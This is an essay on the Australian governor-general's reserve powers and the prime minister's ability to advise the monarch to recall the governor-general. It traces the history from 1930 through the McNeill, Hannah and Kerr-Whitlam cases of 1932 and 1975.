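# Governors-General Removable by the Prime Ministers They Are Meant to Check

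## What are reserve powers, and who can remove the person who holds them?

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and a number of smaller countries share a monarch with the United Kingdom. Lawyers call these countries realms. The monarch lives in Britain, so in each of the other realms a governor-general performs the head of state's functions, which include opening and dissolving parliament, signing bills into law and appointing the prime minister. The prime minister may run the government only while a majority in the lower house of parliament supports it. In Australia the lower house is the House of Representatives and the upper house is the Senate.

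The Australian governor-general has enormous power on paper but in practice uses nearly all of it on advice. Advice is a formal recommendation by ministers, which convention normally obliges the monarch or governor-general to follow. A convention is a rule of constitutional conduct that politicians and officials treat as binding but that courts generally do not enforce. Much of Australian government depends on conventions, including the office of prime minister, which the Constitution never mentions.

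Supply is parliament's grant of the money a government needs to operate. Parliament has a hold over ministers because a government without supply soon cannot pay its staff or its bills. The need for supply also creates a problem peculiar to Australia, where a prime minister needs the confidence of the House alone but the Senate can hold up the budget. A government can therefore keep its House majority and still run out of money.

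### The reserve powers

A reserve power is one that the monarch or governor-general may use without ministers' advice, or against it. Davidson (2025), in *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers*, follows the constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey in treating three of them as the classic ones:

- Appointing a prime minister. In January 1918 Billy Hughes resigned after losing a referendum on conscription, and offered no advice about a successor. The governor-general, Sir Ronald Munro Ferguson, interviewed representatives of every section of the House, decided that nobody else could form a stable government, and commissioned Hughes again.
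- Refusing a dissolution, that is, refusing a prime minister's request for an early election. Andrew Fisher made such a request in 1909 after a defeat in the House. The governor-general turned him down and Alfred Deakin formed a government from the existing members. The Parliament of Australia's *Powers and functions of the Governor-General* lists two earlier refusals, in 1904 and 1905.
- Dismissing a prime minister. In 1932 the governor of New South Wales, Sir Philip Game, dismissed the state's premier, Jack Lang, over a circular that in Game's view directed public servants to break the law. Only one governor-general of Australia has done the same to a prime minister: Sir John Kerr, who dismissed Gough Whitlam in 1975 as supply ran out.

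Lawyers disagree about whether a governor-general has other reserve powers, such as refusing to sign a bill, forcing an election nobody has requested, or summoning a parliament that the prime minister is avoiding. Twomey gives an example in *The Unrecognised Reserve Powers*, a lecture at the High Court of Australia. In 1994 the prime minister of Solomon Islands admitted that he had lost his majority but kept governing and refused to call parliament. The country's Court of Appeal held that the governor-general could summon it without advice. Four years later the same court held that no such power existed.

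Twomey defends keeping these powers vague mainly on the ground of ministerial responsibility. Ministers' advice binds the governor-general because ministers answer to an elected house that can remove them. If a prime minister has lost the support of that house and refuses to leave office, that reason no longer applies, and somebody other than the prime minister has to settle who governs next. She also cites the rule of law, which might justify dismissing a prime minister who persists in serious illegality, though she would normally leave questions of legality to the courts.

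The second ground, lawbreaking, is more disputed. Australia's Constitutional Commission, which reported in 1988 and included Whitlam, wanted the House of Representatives to deal with a prime minister who broke the law. Its own advisory committee had recommended a power of dismissal, limited by a role for the High Court. The Parliament of Australia's *Curiously ill-defined*, a chapter by the former senator David Hamer, supports the committee's position. Hamer objects that "the House" usually means the governing party's own members, and he thinks it quite likely that Lang's colleagues would have stood by him even after a criminal conviction. This is a guess about 1932, but it is fair to worry that a majority is a poor judge of the leader to whom it owes its position.

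Davidson adds that the reserve powers may work even when nobody uses them, because a prime minister who knows that dismissal is possible may behave more moderately. Nobody can say how often this happens, since a prime minister who decides against doing something leaves little evidence of it.

The men who drafted Australia's Constitution in the 1890s deliberately left these conventions out of it. Edmund Barton, the lead drafter, wanted them unwritten, as they were in England, and feared ridicule in London if the bill strayed beyond law. He also valued the flexibility. The judge and politician H. V. Evatt attacked the result in 1936, arguing that vague powers would lead an over-careful governor-general to do nothing and an over-zealous one to act without good grounds. He proposed writing the rules down. Even with clear rules, however, a governor-general would still have reason to be careful,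 because they could lose the job.

### Two people who can remove each other

Section 2 of the Constitution, as published by the Parliamentary Education Office, provides for a governor-general "appointed by the Queen" who exercises the monarch's powers "during the Queen's pleasure". The wording dates from Victoria's reign, and the monarch is now a king. The section doesn't mention a prime minister, set a fixed term or list grounds for removal. Section 3 forbids any change to a governor-general's salary during their time in office, but it doesn't protect them from removal.

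By convention, the prime minister chooses the governor-general and the monarch makes the appointment on the prime minister's advice, usually for five years. In a recall, the monarch ends the appointment early, also on the prime minister's advice. McKeown (2003), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Office of Governor-General*, a research note for Australia's Parliamentary Library, found no criteria for such a dismissal and no Australian governor-general who had been dismissed this way.

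The governor-general may dismiss the prime minister, and the prime minister may advise the monarch to recall the governor-general. The order in which they act matters a good deal because only a responsible minister can give the monarch binding advice. Once dismissed, a prime minister no longer has the standing to ask for a recall. Twomey calls the resulting contest a race to the palace.

Hamer calls the arrangement "surely absurd" but defends half of it. He argues that somebody must be able to remove a governor-general who starts using the office's paper powers on his own initiative, and he sees no practical way to do so except quick dismissal. Australia's failed 1999 republic proposal followed the same reasoning and would have let the prime minister dismiss the president immediately. Each power of removal is defensible on its own, but the problem is their combination, which nobody deliberately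 chose.

### How the power of recall moved to Australia

When the Australian colonies federated in 1901, British ministers advised the monarch on appointing and removing the governor-general, who acted partly as their representative. An Australian prime minister who wanted a governor-general removed had to persuade the government in London, which the governor-general could not dismiss. In Hansard (1911), the official record of the British parliament, a member asks the colonial secretary whether Australia's government had any way to end a deadlock with a governor-general who refused its advice. Today the Australian prime minister can advise the monarch directly to remove the governor-general.

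In 1926 the Imperial Conference, a periodic meeting of the governments of Britain and its self-governing dominions, recognised the dominions as Britain's equals. A governor-general who answered to British ministers was inconsistent with that equality. According to the Constitution Society's *Records of the Imperial Conference* (1926), the delegates therefore declared that the governor-general represented the Crown, "holding in all essential respects the same position" as the King held in Britain, and was no longer the agent of the British government.

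The conference report did not settle who would advise the King on appointments from then on. The Irish government gave its own answer in *Press statement by Ernest Blythe on the appointment and functions* (Blythe, 1927), which announced that the King appointed a governor-general on the sole advice of the dominion concerned. In 1930, Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, read the same report as leaving the old procedure more or less unchanged.

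In March 1930 the Labor cabinet of James Scullin proposed Sir Isaac Isaacs, a judge of Australia's High Court, as the first Australian-born governor-general. Waugh (2011), in *An Australian in the Palace of the King–Emperor*, reconstructs what followed from the royal and government archives. George V wanted to choose his own representative, and his private secretary, Lord Stamfordham, reported that he was "horrified". The King complained that he did not know Isaacs, and that Isaacs was 75 and a former politician. Scullin would not offer another name, but he agreed to wait for the Imperial Conference that autumn.

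The delegates of 1930 based their reasoning on the declaration of 1926. The governor-general now represented the King alone, so only the King and the dominion had an interest in the appointment. As in other matters, the King would act on the advice of responsible ministers. These had to be the dominion's own ministers, who would consult him informally first. The text, reproduced in the Australian Monarchist League's *Annexure 10* (1930), also covers the channel of communication and even the wording of the document of appointment, but it doesn't mention removal.

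Stamfordham had been privately asking whether the King could refuse Scullin, and he consulted Hugh Macmillan, a newly appointed judge in the House of Lords. In a memorandum of 8 November 1930, Macmillan wrote that it was inappropriate for a ministry to install its own nominee, especially as the power to advise on appointment "must presumably carry with it the power also to advise as to removal". But he advised the King not to force the issue, because Scullin could respond to a refusal by resigning and fighting an election on the question, and if Scullin won, the Crown would be humiliated. The King gave way on 29 November, but told Scullin that he did not like the appointment.

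The most important consequence of the new system for the balance between the two offices began as an inference, qualified by the word "presumably", in a confidential paper about whether the King could refuse to appoint an elderly judge.

Isaacs, the first governor-general whom an Australian government had chosen in this way, was Chief Justice by the time of his appointment. He was giving up a post for life for one that a change of government might end, so he asked for security of tenure, meaning protection against removal except on set grounds or by a set procedure. He obtained only a letter from Scullin, dated 19 January 1931, purporting to guarantee him the usual five years so that he could do his work "without fear or favor or expectation of favor". The letter had no legal force against a later prime minister; at most it would have made a recall embarrassing. Waugh points out that Isaacs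 was also giving up a judicial salary, so the request was partly about money.

Within weeks, members of the House of Lords pointed out the consequence in a debate recorded in Hansard (1931). Lord Stanley of Alderley, a former governor of Victoria, argued that the ministers who now advised on a governor-general's appointment would also advise on the recall. He said a governor-general who disagreed with them would have to give in or leave office, and one who tried to protect the constitution would be "rejected and recalled by the faction who happen to be in power". Viscount Novar, who as Sir Ronald Munro Ferguson had reappointed Hughes in 1918, blamed an "omission" in the earlier reform, which had not protected the King's say in choosing a governor-general.

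Stanley predicted that an independent governor-general would back down for fear of recall, but his evidence was weak. He cited Queensland, where about ten years earlier the government had wanted to abolish the state's upper house and voters had rejected the idea in a referendum. A locally appointed lieutenant-governor, whom Stanley described as a friend of the party in power, then created enough new members to vote the chamber out of existence. That case involved choosing a sympathetic person in the first place, so it does not show that an independent one would back down. Lord Stonehaven, who had just finished a term as governor-general that began before the 1926 reform and ended after it, said in the same debate that Australian governments of both parties had honoured the new arrangements in letter and spirit. But London had appointed him under the old system, and he had left before any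 crisis tested the new one.

Australians never voted on this change. The Constitution can be amended only by referendum, but the wording of section 2 stayed the same when the monarch began taking advice from different ministers. Ken Parish makes the point about voters in Club Troppo's *Unloading the Duelling Constitutional Six Shooters*, though he dates the new position from the Statute of Westminster, the British act of December 1931 that confirmed the dominions' legislative independence. Isaacs had taken office that January, so the conferences had already made the change. The reform did not extend to the Australian states. Their governors continued to hold office on the advice of British ministers until the Australia Acts of 1986, so for half a century state premiers lacked the direct route to a recall that a prime minister had.

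### What would make the power credible

An emergency power is credible when both sides expect its holder, here the governor-general, to use it once the conditions for its use are met. Credibility depends on more than law. The governor-general had the same legal authority to dismiss a prime minister after 1930 as before, but now risked being removed while preparing to use it.

That danger could lead a governor-general to do nothing, as Stanley feared, and a prime minister who counted on this would have no reason for restraint. Or the governor-general might act sooner, and without letting the prime minister see it coming. Hamer is sure that the possibility of recall was a factor in Kerr's failure to give Whitlam any hint in 1975. A governor-general who behaves like that still has a power that a prime minister must take seriously, but can no longer warn him that dismissal will follow unless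 he takes a stated step. Such a warning is perhaps the best hope of never having to dismiss anyone.

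## How quickly and how surely can a prime minister secure a recall?

The Australian Constitution sets out no procedure for a recall. Lawyers know the steps from palace practice and a few documented cases, of which Dublin in 1932 has the fullest records. The length of the process matters because governors-general keep their office, including the power to dismiss the prime minister, until the recall takes effect.

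### The steps of a recall

A prime minister will usually try an informal approach first, either by sounding out the palace or by asking the governor-general to resign. An unwelcome proposal can be dropped at this stage without anyone having refused it. In 1932 Éamon de Valera, who as president of the Executive Council was in effect prime minister of the Irish Free State, wanted his governor-general, James McNeill, to resign. The Feilding Star's *Irish Free State* (1932), a report from London, says that de Valera's deputy, Seán T. O'Kelly, had already raised McNeill's removal with a British minister at a meeting in Ottawa.

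If the informal approach fails, the prime minister has to put the advice in writing, but the formal submission can be very short. In *Handwritten memorandum from John J. Hearne to Joseph P. Walshe*, Hearne (1932), the legal adviser to Ireland's Department of External Affairs, concluded that the submission's first paragraph, advising the King to end McNeill's appointment, was all that the law required. This would count as a "removal" under the Letters Patent, the royal document that created the office. Hearne did want the King to be told what would happen afterwards, because the government did not intend to name a successor straight away.

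The submission then goes to the monarch's private secretary, who handles correspondence with governments and governors-general. *Myths of the palace plot to sack Whitlam debunked* (Twomey, 2020) reports that Elizabeth II insisted on formal written advice, sent queries, requested legal opinions and asked for the governor-general's response. The last request matters when a prime minister is trying to secure a recall before being dismissed, because it alerts a governor-general who did not already know about the recall.

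Distance doesn't explain why a recall takes time. In the Australian Monarchist League's *Sir William Heseltine Interviewed* (2020), the Queen's former assistant private secretary remembers learning of Whitlam's dismissal by telephone at about two in the morning, London time. A prime minister could have telephoned just as easily, but according to The Spectator Australia's *Recalling the Governor-General* (2022), the palace had told Kerr's official secretary that a call from Whitlam would not be enough and that he would have to make his case in writing.

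Next the monarch approves the recall and the government announces it. Approval and departure can be weeks apart, as they were in McNeill's case, though a prime minister in a hurry would presumably ask for the recall to take effect immediately. The phrase "during the Queen's pleasure" does not require a period of notice. Whitlam later told the lawyer David Flint that a prime minister could recommend a new governor-general, which would combine removal and replacement in one piece of advice.

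If the prime minister has not named a successor, somebody has to act in the vacancy. In the Irish Free State it was the Chief Justice. Australia used dormant commissions, which are standby authorities to act as governor-general. Whitlam (1975) explains in the media release *Sir Colin Hannah* that the Queen issued them to some state governors on the prime minister's advice, and that the most senior of these governors would step in when needed. An Australian prime minister who removed a governor-general would therefore get a state governor in the meantime. The state governors in 1975 had been appointed on the advice of British ministers, so the prime minister could not count on a friendly one.

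### Whether the monarch may refuse

Most people who have had to deal with the question think the monarch must give way in the end. Sir Martin Charteris, the Queen's private secretary in 1975, told Kerr in *Letter from the Palace* (1975) that she would finally have "no option". The political correspondent of London's *Daily Telegraph* took a similar view of McNeill's case, according to an October 1932 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. He thought de Valera's advice was "quite constitutional" under the resolutions of 1926 and 1930, and that Britain could not intervene. He gave the appointment of Isaacs as an example of the new procedure.

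Macmillan warned George V in 1930 that refusing an appointment could lead to an election fought against the palace, and the same warning applies to recalls. Refusing a recall would, if anything, be harder to defend, because the King would be keeping in office someone the elected government had publicly disowned.

The Spectator Australia's article, whose author has written a book defending Kerr, argues by contrast that a prime minister's advice to the monarch about the governor-general is only a recommendation. It bases this on section 61 of the Constitution, which makes the governor-general the person who exercises executive power. On this reading, the prime minister's binding advice is addressed to the governor-general and concerns government business. The article argues that the monarch should accept a recommendation to remove the governor-general only for incapacity or serious misconduct,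 and certainly not while the governor-general is exercising powers that may affect the prime minister personally.

The last point has some force, since a prime minister who advises the recall of somebody about to dismiss him is judging his own case. But the author concedes that he may be wrong in law, and his argument goes too far. If advice about the office does not bind the monarch, the monarch can also reject a prime minister's nominee, a position George V gave up over Isaacs's appointment. The monarch would also be personally responsible for settling another country's political crisis.

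Narrower exceptions may exist. By Twomey's reasoning about ministerial responsibility, a monarch would have a better reason to ignore a prime minister who had lost a vote of confidence and refused to leave. Twomey also suggests that a governor-general might decline advice to commit a manifest breach of the law, and the monarch could perhaps do the same. Neither would have helped Kerr much, because Whitlam kept his majority in the House throughout and advising a recall under section 2 is lawful, whatever the motive.

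De Valera's own officials did expect the King to resist some kinds of advice. In *Memorandum from Joseph P. Walshe to Eamon de Valera* (1932), Walshe, the head of the External Affairs department, warned that the King could hardly accept advice to change the procedure by which a named individual became his representative, and that such advice would bring on "a major Constitutional crisis". But Walshe was writing about redesigning the office, two weeks after the announcement that McNeill would leave it.

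### How delay differs from refusal

In a tactical delay, the monarch slows action on advice without formally refusing it. The palace can do this through ordinary queries and requests for legal opinions, which also serve a legitimate purpose because it needs to know that the advice is genuine and lawful and that the person giving it is still prime minister. The tactic is useful largely because an outsider could not easily tell a careful check from stalling.

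A monarch who delays by asking questions avoids the main danger of a refusal, because the prime minister has no decision to campaign against. Twomey calls the Queen's approach "masterly inactivity" and reports that the delay usually ended in a resignation or some other local settlement before the Queen had to act. In Tuvalu in 2013, parliament settled the matter first. Her book *The Veiled Sceptre* treats tactical delay as a way of "effectively refusing advice", and that seems right when the advice is useful only briefly. A month of correspondence amounts to a refusal if supply runs out in three weeks, but a prime minister with a secure majority and a year to spare can answer every query and get the recall.

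In Pearls and Irritations' *The Palace Letters show that the Palace effectively encouraged John Kerr* (2020), David Solomon, a former press secretary to Whitlam, asks whether the governor-general could still dismiss the prime minister while the recall is delayed. This appears to be legally possible, since the appointment continues until the monarch ends it. A dismissal would also stop the recall. But it would be politically difficult, because a governor-general who dismisses a prime minister after learning that the prime minister has asked for their recall will look as though they acted to save their own job. Kerr himself thought that a delay would leave him unable to act.

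### James McNeill and de Valera, 1932

De Valera came to power in 1932 wanting to reduce the governor-general's office and eventually abolish it. *A considered policy*, a two-part account by an archivist at University College Dublin (UCD) for UCD Cultural Heritage Collections, traces de Valera's quarrel with the governor-general, McNeill, through both men's papers. On 23 April two ministers walked out of a reception at the French legation when McNeill and his wife arrived. McNeill demanded an apology and did not get one. In June the government kept him out of the official welcome for a large Catholic congress in Dublin.

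On 7 July McNeill wrote to de Valera that he would publish their correspondence unless he received an apology. "I know that you can have me removed," he added. De Valera formally asked him not to publish. McNeill complained in his reply, *Letter from James McNeill to Eamon de Valera* (McNeill, 1932), that the government would allow him nothing but "silent acceptance", and he released the letters. He also told the King's private secretary, Sir Clive Wigram, that resigning would save him trouble but would not be the more honourable way to serve.

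The fear of recall did not silence McNeill, but all he had to lose was a post he said he had never sought, with only months left in his term. He was defending the dignity of his office, not threatening to dismiss anyone, so de Valera had no need to hurry the recall.

The surviving papers and press reports allow a fairly close reconstruction of what followed:

- 5 September: Hearne sends his draft submission to Walshe.
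- 9 September: the date that the archive gives for de Valera's submission to the King.
- 14 September: the first of Wigram's memoranda about it, in a series that runs to 17 November.
- 3 October: the Irish high commissioner in London announces McNeill's departure.
- 31 October or 1 November: McNeill leaves office, the accounts differing by a day.

The announcement came 24 days after the submission, and McNeill left about four weeks later, so the process took a little over seven weeks. Much of it seems to have stayed private. *Causes Surprise*, a wireless report of 4 October in Papers Past, describes "intense surprise" in London and Dublin, although the bad relations between the two men were well known.

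It is less clear whether McNeill was removed or retired early. UCD Cultural Heritage Collections reports in the second part of its account that de Valera withdrew his request and that McNeill, who was due to retire at the end of the year, retired on 1 November instead. But the first part says that McNeill refused to resign and forced the government to remove him. Twomey's book also calls the case a removal.

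Reports of how McNeill left office differed from the first day. The high commissioner's announcement, printed in the Rotorua Morning Post's *Official Statement* (1932), says that the King, on de Valera's advice, had approved McNeill "relinquishing" the office. A second report on the same page, the Rotorua Morning Post's *M'Neill Resigns* (1932), says that McNeill lunched with the King and handed in his resignation. All of this would fit a compromise in which de Valera dropped the demand for a formal termination once McNeill agreed to go early, though that is a guess. The accounts agree that de Valera got McNeill to leave before his term ended, and none mentions a refusal by the King.

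Replacing him took longer. The announcement from Dublin proposed that three judges, including the Chief Justice, would carry out the duties temporarily. Walshe advised de Valera on 18 October that only the Chief Justice could do so, and only after swearing an oath of allegiance to the King. The Chief Justice, Hugh Kennedy, refused. According to Archontology's *Irish Free State*, he wrote at length to de Valera and the King, and at one point suggested that the King could manage without a representative. The office stayed vacant until Domhnall Ua Buachalla took it on 26 November, eleven weeks after the submission. The wait was tolerable for de Valera but would be too long for a prime minister who needed a governor-general's signature within days.

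### Sir Colin Hannah's dormant commission, 1975

The closest thing to a test of how quickly the palace would act in Kerr's time concerned a state governor. On 15 October 1975 Sir Colin Hannah, the Governor of Queensland, told a business lunch in Brisbane that the Whitlam government's "fumbling ineptitude" was to blame for the state of the economy, according to a biography published by the United Service Club. Governors are supposed to stay out of politics. That same day the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, announced that his parties would block the budget in the Senate. Whitlam called Hannah "the palindromic pro-consul", the nickname behind the title of Farnsworth's *Palindromic Pro-Consul Speaks Out*. He advised the Queen to revoke Hannah's dormant commission.

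The National Archives of Australia's *The Governor-General's periodic confidential reports to the Queen* (2020), which summarises the letters between Kerr and the palace, gives the dates in between. On 20 October, Kerr reported that Whitlam intended to withdraw Hannah's commission. Charteris discussed Hannah's speech and commission in a letter of 23 October. Whitlam announced the revocation on 26 October, and the next day Charteris replied to Kerr's letter about the plan, confirming that the Queen had already acted.

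The announcement came eleven days after the speech, but only six days after Kerr reported the plan. The summary does not give the date of Whitlam's formal advice, so the palace may have taken even less time to act. This is decent evidence that the palace could act on a prime minister's advice within days, during a supply crisis, when it saw no reason to hold back.

Hannah's case is a poor guide to how long the recall of Kerr would have taken. Hannah lost a standby authority that he was not using and kept his actual job. He was in no position to dismiss Whitlam, so the palace could not be accused of taking sides by acting quickly or slowly. He had also broken the rule of neutrality in a public speech, which left little for a private secretary to query. Kerr had made no such speech, and Whitlam would have been asking the palace to remove the man who was considering whether to dismiss him. It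 is hard to believe that the palace would have handled that request in the same way. But Whitlam would have pressed much harder for an answer about Kerr than about Hannah, so the recall might have taken less than eleven days.

The Hannah affair also shows how much depended on whose advice counted. Whitlam could advise the Queen about the dormant commission because it was a federal matter, but the governorship was a state matter, on which British ministers advised her. Twomey's book lists an "aborted removal" of Queensland's governor in 1975. The state's premier, Joh Bjelke-Petersen, wanted Hannah's term extended, and the National Archives of Australia's *palace letters summary part 4* (2020) mentions his meetings in London on the subject the following July. He did not get the extension either, and Hannah served until his term ended on 20 March 1977.

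### Recalls and resignations elsewhere

In St Lucia, a change of governor-general followed a change of government. Sir Allen Lewis resigned in 1980 while the Labour Party was in power, and Boswell Williams, who had sat in the legislature until the year before, replaced him. John Compton returned as prime minister in 1982. That December the Queen removed Williams, and Lewis became governor-general again. Murphy's review of *Viceregalism* (2023), a collection of essays on the Crown's representatives, identifies St Lucia as a country where governors-general were repeatedly caught up in arguments about their party loyalties.

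| Holder | Who asked | Why | How long it took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James McNeill, Irish Free State, 1932 | Éamon de Valera | Quarrel over slights to the office and the publication of letters | 24 days from submission to announcement; a little over seven weeks to departure | Left early; accounts differ on whether he retired or was removed |
| Sir Colin Hannah, Queensland, 1975 (dormant commission only) | Gough Whitlam | Public attack on the federal government | 11 days from speech to announcement | Lost the standby authority; stayed as governor until 1977 |
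| Boswell Williams, St Lucia, 1982 | John Compton | Apparently his party ties | Within the year of Compton's return to office | Removed |

Twomey's book also records the removal of Ceylon's governor-general in 1962 and of the Governor of St Kitts in 1981, two years before independence. Papua New Guinea's governor-general resigned in 1991. The book lists two changes in Tuvalu under 1993, the replacement of Sir Toaripi Lauti and the removal of Sir Tomu Sione. Replacement can be gentler, because once a governor-general's initial term has expired, the prime minister need only advise appointing someone else. In St Kitts in 2015, the governor-general's resignation was, in Twomey's phrase, "trumped by removal".

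Of the departures she covers from 1932 to 2015, eight were removals and nine were resignations. Grenada's in 1974 could be counted as either. Attempts at removal failed in Pakistan in 1953, Queensland in 1975 and Tuvalu in 2013.

These figures mix governors-general with the governors of states and colonies, and they include resignations that prime ministers did not seek. Requests that a prime minister dropped after the palace privately discouraged them may have left no record. The figures therefore can't be read as a success rate, but the number of resignations fits Twomey's account that delay tends to lead to resignation. A resignation obtained under threat of recall gives the prime minister the same vacancy to fill, and the monarch never has to decide whether the advice was binding.

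## How did the threat of recall shape Kerr's decision in 1975?

On 16 October 1975 the Australian Senate put off a vote on the Labor government's budget. Malcolm Fraser's conservative coalition, which controlled the Senate, called the government unfit to lead and wanted an election for the House of Representatives. Gough Whitlam had a majority in the House and refused to call one at the Senate's demand. He preferred an election for half the Senate. His ministers worked on a scheme for public servants to borrow from banks against certificates of what the government owed them. The Senate blocked the budget twice more. Money for public servants' pay would probably last until the end of November, and 13 December was the last practical date for an election before Christmas.

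Whitlam had chosen Sir John Kerr as governor-general in 1974. On 11 November 1975, Kerr dismissed him without warning and made Fraser caretaker prime minister. In his public statement that day, which the National Archives of Australia holds, Kerr argued that a prime minister who cannot obtain supply must resign or call a general election. He didn't mention recall in it or explain why he gave no warning.

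The evidence about recall comes from Kerr's letters to the palace, his private notes and the memories of people he confided in, though memories of this affair tend to favour the person recalling it. Kerr wrote to the palace constantly, and the National Archives of Australia released the 212 letters in 2020, after Whitlam's biographer, Jenny Hocking, took her case for their release to the High Court. The Australian Monarchist League, which campaigns to keep the monarchy, has posted transcriptions of many of them, mostly under the heading *Letter from Sir John Kerr*. Its introductions defend Kerr, but its transcriptions match the passages that RNZ (2020) and other news outlets also quoted.

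### A joke or a threat?

The threat of recall came up before the Senate blocked supply. In *Mason Disputes Details But Largely Confirms Kerr's Account Of Their Discussions* (2012), Sir Anthony Mason, a High Court judge and close friend of Kerr's, dated their first talk about dismissing Whitlam to August 1975. Shortly afterwards, Kerr told him about a conversation with Geoffrey Yeend, a senior official in the prime minister's department. As Mason remembered it, Yeend had said in confidence that the government planned to seek Kerr's recall if he showed any sign of intending to dismiss Whitlam.

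Kerr's note of the conversation, which Mason quotes, is less definite. Yeend asked what would happen if Kerr considered taking action himself, and added, "There could be a race to the palace." Kerr replied that he did not have to go to the palace. He recorded that Yeend's remark "shattered" him, and that he regretted his answer because he could not tell whether Yeend was speaking only for himself. The answer was correct, though, because Kerr could dismiss Whitlam with his own signature.

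In mid-September Kerr and Whitlam were in Port Moresby for Papua New Guinea's independence celebrations. In a letter of 20 September, Kerr described a friendly talk there in which Whitlam argued that dismissing him would not work, because Fraser would probably need new legislation to obtain supply and the House would reject it. Whitlam conceded that Fraser might legally be able to revive the bills the House had already passed. Kerr told the palace that his mind was open and that he might "decide at the last moment what to do".

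Kerr also told Prince Charles, who was representing the Queen, that Whitlam might advise her to end Kerr's appointment. Kerr's letter of 20 September doesn't mention this, and the palace heard it from Charles. Kerr may also have told Charles that he was "considering having to dismiss the government", a remark Hocking quotes in *'I never had any doubts about the Palace's attitude'*. The quotation appears to come from a journal that, according to The Conversation's *Archive records shed new light on UK role in Whitlam's dismissal*, Kerr wrote in 1980, and it is firmer than anything in his letters from September 1975.

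Charteris replied for the Queen on 2 October that if Whitlam advised her to recall Kerr, she would take "most unkindly" to it and there would be "considerable comings and goings", but in the end she would have to follow the advice. He assumed Whitlam would want "somebody more amenable to his wishes". He hoped that thinking about these possibilities would make them less likely.

On 16 October, the day the Senate put off the budget vote, Whitlam and Kerr attended a dinner for the prime minister of Malaysia. The Bay Post's *Quotes from the Palace Letters* prints Kerr's account of what Whitlam said before the dinner, from a letter Kerr wrote to Charteris the next day. Whitlam remarked that it could be a question of "whether I get to the Queen first for ..." or whether Kerr dismissed him first. "We all laughed," Kerr wrote, but he also said that Whitlam "would claim" to have been joking. According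 to the National Archives of Australia, Kerr added in the letter that the two men remained friendly.

After the dismissal, Kerr described Whitlam's talk of a race to the palace as more serious. On 20 November he called it a threat and wrote that Whitlam had raised the idea several times, sometimes as a joke and sometimes less so, but always with "underlying seriousness". By then Kerr had a controversial decision to justify, so the letter of 17 October is the better guide to how the remark sounded at the time. But he had worried about recall since August, and he thought the joke worth reporting to the Queen within a day.

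### Mason's advice to warn Whitlam

In their August conversation, Mason told Kerr that fairness required him to offer Whitlam a general election before dismissing him. Whitlam would be better off fighting an election as prime minister than after being dismissed. Mason says that Kerr never questioned this.

Kerr and Mason discussed the matter again on Sunday 9 November. Kerr was staying at Admiralty House in Sydney, next door to the prime minister's residence, so he asked Mason to meet him at a house in North Sydney, where Whitlam would not find out. Kerr said he had decided to dismiss Whitlam. After dinner that evening, he said he would simply hand Whitlam a letter. Mason told Kerr to say first that he would have to dismiss Whitlam unless Whitlam agreed to a general election. "I know that," Kerr replied. Mason warned that people might otherwise accuse Kerr of deception, and that Whitlam might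 ask for time to think. Kerr made no comment, and asked Mason to draft a letter of dismissal. Mason drafted one, but Kerr did not use it.

Hocking (2015), in *Why Didn't They Warn Whitlam?*, doubts Mason's claim that he insisted on a warning to Whitlam. On 10 November the Chief Justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, advised Kerr in writing that dismissing Whitlam was consistent with his constitutional authority and duty. The advice did not mention a warning, and Mason approved it when Barwick showed it to him. Hocking finds this very hard to reconcile with Mason's claim.

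The two can be reconciled, because Barwick was advising on Kerr's authority, and Mason could agree that the authority existed while believing that fairness required a warning first. But we have only Mason's word that he advised a warning, and he gave it publicly 37 years later, after Hocking had found Kerr's record of their talks. Pearls and Irritations' *Anthony Mason's legacy* (2026) describes that record as fourteen typed pages, in which Kerr credits the conversations with "fortifying me for the action I was to take". Mason's readiness to draft the letter straight after Kerr had ignored his advice can't have discouraged Kerr. If Mason did advise a warning, Kerr knew he had that alternative when he chose to stay silent.

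### The meeting on 11 November

Whitlam went to Yarralumla, the governor-general's residence in Canberra, to recommend a half-Senate election. Kerr wrote in his letter of 11 November that he told Whitlam of his decision before Whitlam could raise the subject. "I shall have to get in touch with the Palace immediately," Whitlam said. Kerr, who had already signed the document, told him that this would be useless because Whitlam was no longer prime minister.

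In the letter of dismissal, Kerr (1975) wrote that he had decided to act if Whitlam persisted in refusing an election, and then told him, "You have persisted in your attitude". Kerr had prepared that sentence before the meeting. It may refer to Whitlam and Fraser's failure to agree that day, which Kerr had made his test for acting, but it cannot describe Whitlam's answer to an ultimatum, because by Kerr's own account he did not give Whitlam one.

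Kerr explained himself to Charteris nine days later. Kerr, in *Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975*, considered whether he should have given Whitlam "say twenty-four hours" to choose between an election and dismissal. He saw several ways in which this could have gone wrong:

- Whitlam might have advised the Queen to remove Kerr immediately. Each man would then have been trying to dismiss the other, "an impossible position for The Queen".
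- The Queen might have complied. A new governor-general, or a state governor filling in, would have faced "the same implacable Prime Minister" without any experience of the crisis.
- The palace might have delayed. Kerr would then have remained in office "with the same problem but impotent", or with more serious decisions to make.

Kerr wrote that he could not take the risk "for the sake of the Monarchy". That reason fits the first danger well, but the other two mainly concern Whitlam. In both, Whitlam stays in office without supply, and the person who could stop him is either new to the crisis or too compromised to act.

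Mason remembers telling Kerr over dinner, on about 19 November, that any published account of their talks would have to include Mason's advice to warn Whitlam. Kerr said nothing. If Mason had the date right, the dinner was the day before Kerr wrote his justification to the palace. The timing may be a coincidence, because journalists were already pressing Kerr to explain how he had made the decision.

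### Did the fear of recall cause the secrecy?

Mason's impression was that Kerr wanted to keep the Queen out of an Australian dispute. Kerr did try to protect her by not telling her of the dismissal in advance, and Charteris later praised his "admirable consideration for Her Majesty's position". But a warning to Whitlam would have involved the Queen only if Whitlam had responded by asking her to recall Kerr. Kerr's wish to protect her was therefore a reason to fear recall, and is hardly a rival explanation for not warning Whitlam.

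There is also reason to doubt how much Kerr's decision depended on a wish to spare the Queen. Rodan (2020), in *Sir John's lack of candour*, points out that a governor-general who wanted to spare her could have written to her office less. He also asks why the monarchy's reputation should have come first in a dispute about who governed Australia.

Kerr may also have given no warning because he thought Whitlam immovable, an explanation that depends less on the threat of recall. Whitlam had said in public and in private that he would govern without supply and permanently break the Senate's power over money bills, and Kerr told Charteris that the subject was "not discussable". If Kerr was sure that Whitlam would not back down, a warning would have carried a risk and achieved nothing.

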